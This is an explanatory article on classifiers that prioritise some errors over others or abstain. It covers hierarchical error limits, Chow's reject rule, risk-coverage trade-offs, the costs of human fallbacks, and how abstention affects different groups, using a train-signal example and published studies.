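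With three classes, the finished classifier decides in two steps. It first answers 1 if the estimated probability of class 1 reaches a threshold t₁. Otherwise, it divides the probability of class 2 by that of class 3, and answers 2 if the ratio reaches a threshold t₂ and 3 if it does not. In the blurred signal example, red is class 1, amber is class 2 and green is class 3. The probability of red is 0.08, and the ratio of amber to green is 0.12 / 0.80 = 0.15. If t₁ is 0.05, the answer is red. If t₁ is 0.10, the answer is amber when t₂ is 0.10 and green when t₂ is 0.20. This procedure is much like the most-useful-output rule, except that each output has its own threshold.

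To choose the thresholds, the algorithm divides the labelled examples at random into parts. It uses one part to train an ordinary classifier that supplies the probabilities, another to choose thresholds, and a third to count the remaining errors. For t₁, it takes n examples of class 1 that played no role in training and sorts them by their estimated probability of class 1. It then sets t₁ equal to the k-th lowest of these values, so that k − 1 of the examples fall below it. The probability that a classifier with this threshold misses more than a share α of class 1 is at most

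v(k, n, α) = Σ C(n, j) α^j (1 − α)^(n − j), summed from j = 0 to k − 1,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The expression is the probability that fewer than k of the n examples would fall below the threshold if the true error were exactly α. The algorithm chooses the largest k for which it does not exceed the tolerance.

Suppose there are 100 examples and both the limit and the tolerance are 5 per cent. The expression equals 0.037 for k = 2 and 0.118 for k = 3, so the algorithm chooses k = 2. Only one of the 100 examples may then fall below the threshold, rather than five, because the guarantee requires a margin. With fewer than 59 examples, the expression exceeds the tolerance even for k = 1, so the method cannot offer the guarantee.

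A simpler approach would let 5 of the 100 examples fall below the threshold. Wang and colleagues tested it on artificial data, using logistic regression (a standard statistical classifier) to supply the probabilities. The average error for class 1 was close to the 5 per cent limit, but the error exceeded 7.4 per cent in one run out of 20. With the hierarchical method, it exceeded 4.5 per cent in one run out of 20.

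The second threshold depends on the first. A member of class 2 counts as under-classified only if it fails both steps, and some members never reach the second step because the classifier has already put them in class 1. If half of class 2 reaches it, the error rate allowed at that step can be set at twice α₂, less a margin for sampling error. In another test on the same artificial data, this adjustment reduced the share of class 3 inputs that logistic regression wrongly placed in class 2 from 8.2 to 4.6 per cent.

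Any value of t₁ below the calculated one also satisfies the first limit, since lowering t₁ only assigns more inputs to class 1. But changing t₁ also changes the permitted t₂, and can increase or reduce the remaining errors. The algorithm therefore tries many values of t₁, calculates t₂ for each, and keeps the pair with the fewest remaining errors on the third part of the data.

### Results for COVID-19 severity

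Wang and colleagues applied the method to data from 864 people, of whom 318 had severe COVID-19, 353 had a mild or moderate case and 193 were healthy. The inputs were measurements of gene activity in blood cells, which they summarised in four ways. They combined each summary with three types of classifier, set all limits and tolerances to 20 per cent, and repeated the experiment over 50 random splits of the data.

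The ordinary classifiers missed between 23 and 47 per cent of the severe cases on average, depending on the summary and the type of classifier. With the hierarchical method, the averages fell to between 16 and 18 per cent. The overall error rate rose in all 12 combinations, by between 0.4 and 5.2 percentage points. The most accurate combination used a support vector machine, another standard type of classifier:

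| Average result | Ordinary classifier | Hierarchical method |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases classified as moderate or healthy | 22.9% | 17.2% |
| Moderate cases classified as healthy | 7.7% | 11.9% |
| Moderate cases classified as severe | 22.2% | 28.8% |
| Healthy people classified as severe | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Healthy people classified as moderate | 16.0% | 10.4% |
| All people misclassified | 25.1% | 26.1% |

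The overall error rate hardly changed, but the errors shifted between groups. The share of severe cases classified correctly rose from 77 to 83 per cent, and the share of healthy people from 80 to 86 per cent. For moderate cases it fell from 70 to 59 per cent. Some of these patients were classified as severe because the threshold for that class was lower. Others were classified as healthy, because the ordinary classifier's rate for this error was well below the 20 per cent limit and the algorithm allowed more of these errors in order to reduce others. An under-classification limit therefore fully protects availability only for the top class, because a classifier can meet the limit for a middle class and still put many of its members in a higher one.

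Reducing missed severe cases caused far more over-classification when the inputs were less informative. With the least informative summary and logistic regression, the share of missed severe cases fell from 47 to 17 per cent, but the classifier labelled 64 per cent of moderate cases and 59 per cent of healthy people as severe, up from 28 and 27 per cent. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but such a classifier can meet a limit only by putting a large share of all people in the top class. A hospital with few beds for severe cases might find it useless even though it meets the limit.

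The guarantee also depends on future patients resembling those used to set the thresholds. The test patients came from the same pooled collection of 20 datasets as the training patients, so the results provide little evidence of how well the limits would hold at a new hospital.

### Strict priority, tolerances and weights

A designer who has chosen an order still has to decide how much more each output matters than the next. Under strict priority, the top output takes absolute precedence, and the others count only if the top one is unaffected. Taken literally, this would make the signal reader answer red for every signal that has any chance of being red, which is nearly every signal. The most-useful-output rule avoids this by applying strict priority only within the plausible set.

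Limits with tolerances set a maximum error rate for each important class. Weights, like the entries in a cost table, represent how bad each error is, so enough needless stops can outweigh a collision. The three approaches respond differently when conditions change. In the example of the 200 ambiguous signals, fog might make another 190 green signals ambiguous while the number of ambiguous red ones stays at 10. The strict reader answers red whenever red is plausible. A second reader may miss at most 10 per cent of red signals, or 6 of the 60, and stays within this limit by answering red for a random 40 per cent of the ambiguous signals. A third uses the cost table to choose the answer with the lower expected cost.

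| Approach | Clear weather: needless stops | Clear weather: dangerous errors | Clear weather: cost | Fog: needless stops | Fog: dangerous errors | Fog: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority for red | 190 | 0 | 950 | 380 | 0 | 1,900 |
| Limit of 10% on missed reds | 76 | 6 | 980 | 152 | 6 | 1,360 |
| Weights from the cost table | 190 | 0 | 950 | 0 | 10 | 1,000 |

In fog, the reader with weights changes its answer from red to green, because preventing one dangerous error would now take 38 needless stops. Someone who trusts the weights will think this sensible, but someone who entered 100 for a collision because the form required a number may be alarmed that the reader passes 10 red signals in fog. The reader with a limit still misses 6 red signals, however many stops that requires. This makes its behaviour easier to predict, but it takes no account of how much harm the stops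 do. Nothing in its rule makes it miss fewer than 6 either, even when doing so would add few stops.

Wang and colleagues prefer error limits to weights because designers can understand an error rate more easily. In one simulation, they searched for weights that gave about the same overall error as their method with limits of 10 per cent. Logistic regression needed weights of 80, 50 and 1 for the three classes, while a random forest, which combines many decision trees, needed 15, 10 and 1. Weights that work for one type of classifier may therefore be quite wrong for another.

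With logistic regression, the weighted version missed 13.5 per cent of the top class, compared with 7.5 per cent for the hierarchical method, but it under-classified only 0.7 per cent of the second class, compared with 5.8 per cent. The second class's weight was higher than necessary, and a smaller one would probably have brought the two methods' results closer together. The comparison therefore shows that good weights are hard to find, but not that weighting cannot work. A designer who knows the losses in money or time, and has accurate probabilities, can also apply those losses directly to each decision, as in the signal example, without searching for training weights.

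### Who sets the order

None of these methods can determine the priority order on its own. *HNPclassifier* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package for the hierarchical method that requires the user to enter the order of the classes, the limits and the tolerances. It has default settings for some technical choices, such as the type of classifier, but not for these three.

The order doesn't have to follow severity. Yang and colleagues note that in Alzheimer's disease, identifying the earlier stages is often more important than identifying the later ones, because early treatment depends on it. Wang and colleagues also allow the order to vary with the context. A hospital looking for people to treat early could therefore need a different order from one allocating nursing care, even for the same patients.

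On the railway, the people who choose the order may not be the ones who suffer from the mistakes. The operator pays for idle trains and might rank green first, while passengers, who would be in the collision, would presumably want red first. The hierarchical method accepts either order. With green first, then amber, then red, it would limit how often the reader answers amber or red at a green signal. Reading a red signal as green would be among the remaining errors, which the method counts only by how often they occur. On the line with 60 red signals in every 1,000, misreading all of them as green would add 6 percentage points to the overall error rate, and the reader could still meet every limit.

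## Abstaining when every answer is too costly

Under all the rules so far, the signal reader has to name a colour, even when every colour has a high expected cost. The last row of its cost table lists another option, handing the image over to the driver. A selective classifier needs a rule for when to abstain like this, and the oldest such rule compares the cost of abstaining with the expected cost of the best answer.

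### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) studied machines that recognise characters, and assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. In the simplest version of the resulting rule, a wrong answer costs 1, a correct answer costs nothing and an abstention costs c. If the classifier answers y for the input x, its expected cost is the probability that y is wrong, 1 − p(y | x). This is smallest for the most probable label, so the classifier should give that label unless

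1 − max p(y | x) > c,

in which case abstaining is cheaper. The costs of separate inputs simply add up, so making the cheaper choice for each one also minimises the total.

If c is 0.1, the classifier answers only when its highest probability is at least 0.9. At exactly 0.9, answering and abstaining have the same expected loss. The classifier would abstain on the blurred signal, where the highest probability is 0.80, but at c = 0.3 it would answer green.

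Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, assume that the penalty for abstaining, c, lies between 0 and 1, because a classifier would always abstain if c were negative and never if c were above 1. The useful range is narrower. With three labels, the highest probability is at least one third, so abstaining never helps once c reaches two thirds. With two labels, the limit is one half.

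### Unequal costs

When some errors are worse than others, the probability of being wrong no longer measures the cost of answering. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023), in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, give the general form. Let ℓ(y, a) be the cost of answering a when the truth is y. The expected cost of the cheapest answer is

r(x) = min over a of Σ p(y | x) ℓ(y, a), summed over all labels y,

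and the classifier should abstain when r(x) > c.

For the blurred signal, the expected costs were 9.2 for green, 4.0 for amber and 4.36 for red, so r(x), the lowest of the three, is 4.0. Handing over to the driver has a cost of only 3, so the reader should hand over. If the cost of the driver's attention were above 4.0, the reader should answer amber instead.

Suppose that other images can only be green or red. The cheapest choice then depends on the probability of red:

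| Probability of red | Cost of answering green | Cost of answering amber | Cost of answering red | Cheapest choice if handing over costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.00 | 2.28 | 4.95 | Green |
| 3% | 3.00 | 2.84 | 4.85 | Amber |
| 4% | 4.00 | 3.12 | 4.80 | Hand over |
| 20% | 20.00 | 7.60 | 4.00 | Hand over |
| 45% | 45.00 | 14.60 | 2.75 | Red |

The reader should hand over to the driver when the probability of red is between about 3.6 and 40 per cent. Above 40 per cent, it should stop the train without asking the driver, even if green is still more likely.

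Many systems abstain when the highest probability falls below a cut-off, which Franc and colleagues believe is the most common method. No cut-off works for this table. The reader should hand over the image with a 4 per cent chance of red, but that image's highest probability is 0.96, so the cut-off would have to be above 0.96. The reader would then also hand over the image with a 45 per cent chance of red, whose highest probability is 0.55, even though answering red is better than handing it over. The highest probability measures how likely an error is but not how much harm it would do, so it puts these two images in the wrong order.

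### Coverage and selective risk

Let s(x) be 1 if the classifier answers the input x and 0 if it abstains. Its coverage φ and selective risk R are

φ = E[s(X)] and R = E[s(X) × loss] / φ,

where E is the average over all inputs. On a test set, coverage is the number of answers divided by the number of inputs, and selective risk is the total loss on the answers divided by their number. If the classifier never answers, its selective risk is undefined.

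A classifier usually has a confidence score and a cut-off, and each cut-off gives one pair of values. A risk-coverage curve shows all the pairs. To compute one, sort the test inputs by confidence and work down the list, adding one answer at a time. Here are ten invented predictions with equal error costs:

| Confidence | Outcome | Coverage if the classifier answers down to this row | Selective risk |
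|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.97 | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.95 | Wrong | 30% | 33.3% |
| 0.92 | Right | 40% | 25.0% |
| 0.88 | Right | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.81 | Right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 0.74 | Wrong | 70% | 28.6% |
| 0.66 | Right | 80% | 25.0% |
| 0.58 | Wrong | 90% | 33.3% |
| 0.51 | Wrong | 100% | 40.0% |

As coverage increases, the risk starts at zero, jumps at the confident mistake in the third row, falls until coverage reaches 60 per cent and then rises unevenly to 40 per cent. The average of the last column, 22.2 per cent, is the area under the curve of risk against coverage. Franc and colleagues interpret it as the selective risk expected when coverage is picked at random. This average is convenient for comparing scores, but it is of little use to an operator who needs 90 per cent coverage, because it includes the risk at coverage as low as 10 per cent.

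Part of the area is unavoidable, because four of the ten predictions are wrong. Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*, compare each curve with an oracle's, which ranks the predictions by their actual errors. In this example, an oracle would put the six right predictions first and its curve would have an area of 11.3 per cent, so about half of the area comes from imperfect ranking.

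When two classifiers' curves cross, which is better depends on the penalty for abstaining. Condessa and colleagues identify three cases in which the penalty does not matter, as long as it lies between 0 and 1. If two rejection methods for the same classifier abstain equally often, the better one gives more right answers. If they give equally many wrong answers, the better one abstains less. If they give equally many right answers, the better one abstains more, because its extra abstentions replace errors. In the table, answering six inputs is therefore better than answering five for any penalty in that range, since both produce one error. Answering eight instead of six adds one right answer and one wrong answer, so it is better only if the penalty for each abstention is more than 0.5.

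### A price, a risk limit or a coverage floor

Some operators cannot say how bad an abstention is relative to an error. Franc and colleagues give the example of errors and abstentions measured in different physical units, such as injuries and hours of work. The operator can instead limit selective risk and maximise coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimise selective risk. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) points out that a minimum coverage suits an operator whose main constraint is how fast somebody can deal with the abstentions. This approach is nearly as old as weighing abstentions against errors, since Chow considered the smallest error rate for a given rejection rate.

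All three approaches can lead to the same cut-off for the ten predictions. The operator answers six inputs under an abstention penalty between 0.25 and 0.50, a risk limit of 20 per cent, or a coverage floor of 60 per cent.

Franc and colleagues prove that this agreement holds whenever the true probabilities are known. Whichever of the three the operator sets, there is an optimal strategy that finds the answer with the lowest expected cost r(x) for each input, gives that answer if r(x) is below a cut-off, and abstains if r(x) is above it. The approaches differ only in how they determine the cut-off and in what they require when r(x) equals it.

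When abstaining has a set price, the cut-off equals that price, but under a risk limit the cut-off is usually higher than the limit. Suppose a reader faces 1,000 images and every error costs 1. The chance of error is 1 per cent for each of 600 clear images, 10 per cent for each of 300 hazy ones and 40 per cent for each of 100 obscured ones. The operator sets a risk limit of 5 per cent, so expected errors may not exceed 5 per cent of the images answered. Answering the clear images produces 6 expected errors where the limit allows 30, which leaves 24 to spare. Each hazy image adds 0.10 expected errors but raises the allowance by only 0.05, so answering all 300 uses up 15 of the spare errors. Each obscured image uses up 0.35, so the remaining 9 are enough for about 26 of them. The cut-off is therefore 0.40, eight times the limit.

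The calculation shows a weakness of risk limits. The reader answers about 26 images with a 40 per cent chance of error on each, only because it is so reliable on other images. If a better camera removed every error on the clear images, the reader would answer about 43 obscured images and the selective risk would still be 5 per cent. An operator who considers a 40 per cent chance of error unacceptable for any image should set a price on abstention below 0.40 instead of a risk limit.

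### Ties at the cut-off

All 100 obscured images have the same expected cost, so the optimal strategy has to treat identical cases differently. The reader can do this by answering each one with probability of about 0.26 and abstaining otherwise. With a coverage floor of 95 per cent, it would answer each with probability 0.5, which gives a selective risk of 5.9 per cent. Answering all of them would also satisfy the floor, but the selective risk would be 7.6 per cent.

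If the penalty for abstaining is exactly 0.40, the tied images add 40 to the reader's total penalty whether it answers all, some or none of them. Franc and Prusa (2019), in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*, point out this contrast, and add that the choice rarely matters in practice because few inputs fall exactly on the cut-off when scores vary continuously. Ties matter more if a classifier reports only a few levels of confidence. A railway inspector might also object to a reader that decides at random whether to answer for a signal, however small the effect on the average penalty.

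### When conditions change

A shared form does not mean that the three approaches behave alike after the operator has fixed the numbers. A price of 0.2, a risk limit of 4 per cent and a coverage floor of 90 per cent all make the reader answer exactly the clear and hazy images. Now suppose dirt on the lens turns 300 of the clear images into obscured ones, and the reader's probabilities correctly reflect this:

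| What the operator fixed | Answers, clean lens | Selective risk, clean lens | Answers, dirty lens | Selective risk, dirty lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 0.2 | 900 | 4% | 600 | 5.5% |
| Risk limit of 4% | 900 | 4% | 450 | 4% |
| Coverage floor of 90% | 900 | 4% | 900 | 17% |

The coverage floor keeps the number of handovers at 100 but quadruples the error rate. The risk limit controls the error rate, but the reader hands over 550 images, including half of the hazy ones it used to answer. With a penalty for each handover, handovers rise from 100 to 400 and the error rate among the answers rises too, although the reader makes slightly fewer errors in total (33 instead of 36). For a railway, the coverage floor looks like the most dangerous of the three, because it forces the reader to guess in the conditions for which the designer let it abstain.

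### Separate limits for each class

The three approaches agree on averages over all inputs. An operator may also want to limit the error rate for each class, because a low overall rate can hide a high rate for a rare class, such as red signals.

The hierarchical method in the previous section limited some errors by allowing others to grow. Kalan, Deng and Hamidi (2026), in *Classification with Abstention Under Class-Conditional Error Constraints*, use abstention to limit both kinds of error in a two-class problem. Their method learns one region for each class, which must contain all but a permitted share of that class's members. It answers where only one region applies and abstains where the two overlap, keeping the overlap as small as the limits allow. They prove that the excess over the smallest possible abstention rate shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of examples,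 so halving it takes about four times as much data. They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case.

Kalan and colleagues limit errors as a share of all members of a class, including those on which the classifier abstained, whereas selective risk is the share of the classifier's answers that are wrong. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (Ndaoud, Radchenko and Rava, 2024) gives an example in which the scores of low-risk and high-risk cases follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the groups are equally large, the best classifier that always answers is wrong 15.9 per cent of the time. To reduce the selective risk to 5 per cent, a classifier has to abstain on scores between about 0.09 and 1.91, which is 43 per cent of all cases. To meet a 5 per cent limit under Kalan and colleagues' definition, it has to abstain on only 31 per cent, but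 7.3 per cent of the answers it gives are wrong.

### What the rule assumes

Chow's rule is optimal if the probabilities are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera et al., 2000) shows that the rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain estimation errors, and proposes a separate cut-off for each class. This helps if the errors differ between classes. For example, a reader that is overconfident about green but not about red should need a higher probability before it answers green.

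*Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) reports an argument by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri that when a learned classifier is too simple for its task, a cut-off on its own confidence is usually not the best way to decide when to abstain. They train a separate function to make that decision, alongside the classifier. This need not conflict with the finding of Franc and colleagues that a cut-off is optimal for any fixed classifier, because their cut-off applies to the true expected cost of the classifier's answers, which may rank inputs quite differently from its confidence.

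Only this ranking has to be right, because the operator can adjust the cut-off afterwards. Franc and colleagues therefore suggest training a second model to predict the classifier's loss on each input. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible second model, the prediction converges to the true expected loss. The second model doesn't need the classifier's probabilities, so the method also works for classifiers that don't produce any.

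The rule also assumes that every abstention has the same cost. In practice the cost includes the reviewer's time and mistakes, and both can depend on the input. If the signal is red, for example, a handover may leave the driver too little time to brake. If the cost of handing over a red signal is 20 instead of 3, the expected cost of handing over the blurred image rises to 0.92 × 3 + 0.08 × 20 = 4.36, and amber, at 4.0, becomes the better choice. Comparing expected costs is still valid, but the designer has to estimate the cost of abstention for each input, using the same uncertain probabilities.

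Finally, the rule treats each decision separately. That is reasonable if the driver receives one blurred image a day, but not if ten arrive in a minute, because each handover then makes the next one slower and more error-prone. A coverage floor of 95 per cent does not prevent this, because it limits only the average. A reader can meet it by answering everything on clear days and handing over nearly every image on a foggy morning. The rule also leaves out the option of waiting. If the train is still far from a signal, the reader can wait for the next image of it, which may be sharper, instead of answering or handing over at once.

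### Whether more abstention always lowers risk

Ndaoud and colleagues prove that, for a classifier that uses the true probabilities, the lowest achievable selective risk never increases as the share of abstentions grows. This is because the classifier drops the inputs with the highest expected error, and removing the highest values from an average cannot raise it.

A real confidence score may make a classifier abstain on the wrong inputs. Doku (2026) shows in *The Confidence Gate Theorem* that, when all errors cost the same, raising the cut-off never lowers the accuracy of the remaining answers if and only if no band of confidence has more accurate answers, on average, than those above it. The ten invented predictions violate this condition. The three answers with confidences from 0.81 to 0.92 are all correct, but one of the three above them is wrong, so raising the cut-off to keep three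 answers instead of six increases the selective risk from 16.7 to 33.3 per cent.

Doku tested the idea on a system that predicts how users will rate films. Its confidence score was the number of known ratings for the user or the film. In one test the users were new, and in another the system learned from earlier ratings and predicted later ones. For the later ratings, Doku also tried abstaining at random and abstaining where five versions of the model disagreed most. The table gives the typical size of the error, in rating points, on the predictions that remained:

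| Share of abstentions | New users, rating counts | Later ratings, rating counts | Later ratings, disagreement | Later ratings, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.057 | 1.027 | 1.024 | 1.027 |
| 5% | 1.034 | 1.023 | 1.014 | 1.028 |
| 10% | 1.027 | 1.021 | 1.008 | 1.026 |
| 15% | 1.021 | 1.028 | 1.003 | 1.024 |
| 20% | 1.015 | 1.034 | 1.004 | 1.025 |
| 25% | 1.012 | 1.035 | 1.001 | 1.028 |

The error fell with every additional abstention for new users, but for later ratings it fell slightly and then rose above its starting point. Doku's explanation is that rating counts show where data is missing but not where tastes have changed, and the tastes of a user with hundreds of old ratings may have changed as much as anyone's. Abstaining when models disagreed worked much better, though the error did not fall perfectly smoothly then either. The differences are small, and random abstention moved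 the error by up to 0.004, so the initial dip could be chance. The later rise is larger than 0.004, but it comes from a single split of one dataset.

A poor confidence score can also cause the problem when the data are fine. In an advertising dataset, Doku ranked shoppers with hand-chosen weights, and the lowest-confidence group made more purchases than the middle group (9.3 against 6.9 per cent). A model trained on the same information put the groups in the right order. A designer can look for such inversions by dividing held-out data into bands of confidence and comparing their accuracy. But a score that passes this check may still fail on other data. Inácio and colleagues found that their ranking of forecasts by expected error became less accurate on a new collection of data, and retraining on some of the new data recovered much of the loss.

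Abstention can improve accuracy as intended but leave very few answers. Doku's system for assigning 10,000 hospital stays to care pathways was right for only 35 per cent of them when it always answered. Its accuracy rose at every cut-off tested, reaching 64 per cent when it answered 23 per cent of the stays and 93 per cent when it answered 3 per cent. At the strictest cut-off it was right 98.6 per cent of the time, but it answered only about 90 stays and left the rest for somebody else.

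## What a refusal costs and who pays

A single cost for abstention, as in Chow's rule, covers several consequences. When Doku's system declines to assign a hospital stay, someone else has to do it and may also make a mistake, and the patient has to wait. If nobody is available, the cost is whatever happens when no one makes the decision. The operator usually pays for the labour, but the delay and mistakes mostly affect the person whose case it is.

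### When the fallback makes mistakes

A classifier should hand an input over only if

expected cost of its own errors > cost of the handover + expected cost of the fallback's errors.

This is Chow's rule with the right-hand side as the cost of abstaining. Suppose an error costs 100, a review by a person costs 3, and on a certain kind of case the classifier errs 10 per cent of the time and the person 8 per cent. If the classifier answers, the expected cost is 0.10 × 100 = 10. If it hands the case to the person, the expected cost is 3 + 0.08 × 100 = 11. The classifier should answer, although the person is more accurate. Over 1,000 cases, the reviews would prevent 20 errors, saving 2,000, but cost 3,000. Handing over has the lower expected cost only if the person errs on fewer than 7 per cent of these cases.

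Both error rates must be measured on the cases that the classifier would hand over. A reviewer who errs on 2 per cent of all cases may do much worse on those that are difficult for a classifier, because a blurred picture is hard for people to classify too.

Some cases can also be worth handing over even when the average case is not. Suppose the classifier errs on 10 per cent of cases throughout, while the person errs on 2 per cent of one half and 14 per cent of the other, which still averages 8 per cent. Handing over the first half costs 5 per case and answering the second half costs 10. The average is 7.5, which is better than handing over every case or answering every case. The designer cannot use the classifier's confidence to separate the two halves, because its error rate is the same in both. The designer also needs to estimate where the person does well.

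The handover cost of 3 in the signal table is based on the driver always reading the signal correctly. For the blurred image, the reader's best answer was amber, at an expected cost of 4.0. If the driver mistakes a red signal for green with probability p and makes no other errors, the expected cost of handing over is 3 + 0.08 × 100 × p. Handing over is still better than answering amber if the driver mistakes fewer than one red signal in eight for green.

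### When too many inputs arrive at once

Handing all 200 ambiguous signals to the driver has a total cost of 200 × 3 = 600, compared with 950 for always answering red and 1,000 for always answering green. If the driver reads three of the 10 red signals as green, the total rises to 900, which is still the lowest of the three. With four such mistakes it rises to 1,000, which is more than the total for always answering red.

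The driver also has to keep up with the handovers. Suppose the train stops automatically whenever the driver has not judged a signal in time. A late handover then takes the driver's attention and also stops the train, needlessly at 19 of every 20 ambiguous signals. The stop adds 4.75 on average to the 3 already counted for the handover. Once 74 of the 200 handovers are late, the total exceeds 950, and the reader would have done no worse by answering red every time.

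Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had a similar problem during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally ask for confirmation before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday. But requests for confirmation spiked, and some cars waited long enough in the backlog to add to the congestion. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis blocked others. Waymo eventually told the fleet to pull over and park.

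Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". A fallback that works on an ordinary day can fail when one cause makes many inputs ambiguous at once. The episode also affected other road users, who had never chosen to depend on Waymo's staff. Smart Cities Dive reports that the company planned an update to make its cars cross dark signals "more decisively". The cars would then presumably send fewer requests to staff and make more of the decisions themselves.

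### How people respond to a handover

The rule above treats the fallback's error rate as fixed, but a handover can change how people decide. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), with 259 clinicians and the records of 45 patients admitted with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, or none of them, and each condition had its own standard treatment.

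Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all of the AI's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld every wrong prediction and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that the model deferred to the clinician. The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the test was about people's reactions and not about the quality of a confidence score. The table covers only the predictions that the system would withhold, about 89 per cent of which were wrong:

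| What the clinician saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions removed nearly all of the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed treatments. The rise in missed treatments from 31 to 42 per cent was statistically significant, while the fall in overall accuracy from 62 to 55 per cent was not. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had all confirmed that it did not mean this. They also point out that for these patients a missed treatment may do more harm than an unneeded one.

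The study was an online survey, and the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the difference from that baseline. Among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before, the rate of missed treatments was only 2 percentage points higher than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among the others. But the two groups also differed in age, sex and profession, and the researchers did not test this comparison for significance. A designer should still measure the fallback's error rate on people who know the classifier has abstained. Here, an estimate based on clinicians working without AI would have been 31 per cent missed treatments instead of 42.

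### When there is no good fallback

On a driverless train, nobody can take over from the signal reader. If the train brakes whenever the reader abstains, then abstaining is the same as answering red. Either response to the blurred signal has an expected cost of 4.36, so the reader should answer amber. In other settings, an abstention leaves someone without help, as when a chatbot refuses a harmless request.

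A simple automatic fallback can fill the gap left by a refusal, but it may miss critical cases. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes an experimental system that sorts written messages from patients in Rwanda into critical, urgent and routine cases. An early version used a keyword matcher whenever no trained model was available. On a set of test messages in Kinyarwanda, the matcher recognised only a small minority of the critical cases and sent most of them to the routine queue with a confident message. Bayizere gives no exact rates because the script that produced them was never saved in the project's repository, so they can't be reproduced.

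He removed the matcher. If the model is missing or cannot classify a message, the system now records no urgency level and returns an error with instructions for staff to assess the patient themselves. The matcher added no work or delay, but it also took away the staff's reason to look at the patient. An open refusal takes a nurse's time, but it at least makes clear that nobody has assessed the case.

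The effect of a refusal also depends on where the case goes next. KinyaMed's queue places declined cases after critical ones but ahead of urgent ones, because an unclassified patient may be in danger. Patients already marked as urgent therefore wait longer whenever the model declines a case. This order seems reasonable, but it is an untested design decision. No patient has used the system, and no clinician has checked its urgency labels.

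### Which groups benefit from abstention

Selective classification can reduce the average error rate while doing little for some groups, or even harming them. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which a misleading clue often accompanies the correct label. For example, chest X-rays that show fluid around the lung often also show a chest tube, because doctors use tubes to drain the fluid. A classifier that relies on the tube will miss the fluid in patients without one, who may still need treatment.

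The researchers formed a group for each combination of label and clue, such as patients with fluid but no device. They trained ordinary classifiers that did not know the groups, made them abstain when their confidence was low, and followed the group that had the lowest accuracy before any abstention:

| Task | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy as abstentions increased |
|---|---|---|
| Hair colour in photographs | Gender | Fell |
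| Waterbird or landbird | Background of water or land | Rose and fell |
| Fluid around the lung | Chest tube or other device | Rose and fell |
| Toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Rose and fell |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rose, but more slowly than in other groups |

In the sentence task, abstaining on half of the inputs raised accuracy from 65 to 75 per cent for the worst group and from 77 to 95 per cent for the next-worst. Both error rates fell, but the worst group's went from about one and a half times the other's to five times.

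To see whether this was more than a side effect of abstaining, Jones and colleagues compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that kept the same numbers of right and wrong predictions at every cut-off, but selected them at random, regardless of group. The worst group did substantially better under random selection. With the real classifiers, the benefits of abstention therefore went disproportionately to groups that already had high accuracy.

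The explanation lies in how confident the classifier is when it is wrong. Give each prediction a margin, which is its confidence if the prediction is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. With a cut-off of 1, the classifier keeps the right answers with margins of at least 1 and the wrong answers with margins of −1 or below. Suppose the margins of two groups follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for group A and −0.5 for group B:

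| Group | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with a cut-off of 1 | Coverage with a cut-off of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| B | 31% | 18% | 38% |

The classifier makes more confident errors than confident right answers on group B, so abstaining on the doubtful cases removes a larger share of the group's right answers than of its errors. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric curves, including this one, a higher cut-off raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts at 50 per cent or more and lowers it otherwise.

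Their remedy is to train the classifier to minimise the average loss of whichever group has the highest loss. This made accuracy more equal between groups before any abstention, and the worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as the classifier abstained more often. But the method requires a group label for every training example. It also addresses only the accuracy of the answers, and the researchers leave the downsides of abstaining, and how abstentions are distributed between groups, to future work.

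### What fair abstention can guarantee

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify disparities when the model is most uncertain about under-represented groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) measured abstention in models that predict students' performance, with the cut-off set so that they abstained on 20 per cent of cases overall. Rates were similar for female, male and unspecified-gender students, at 19 to 22 per cent, but differed more by school year, at 15 to 18 per cent for years 5 to 8 and 22 to 29 per cent for years 9 to 11. The paper does not consider this unfair, because the older students' rates matched the difficulty of predicting their results. An operator who wanted equal rates would need a separate cut-off for each group.

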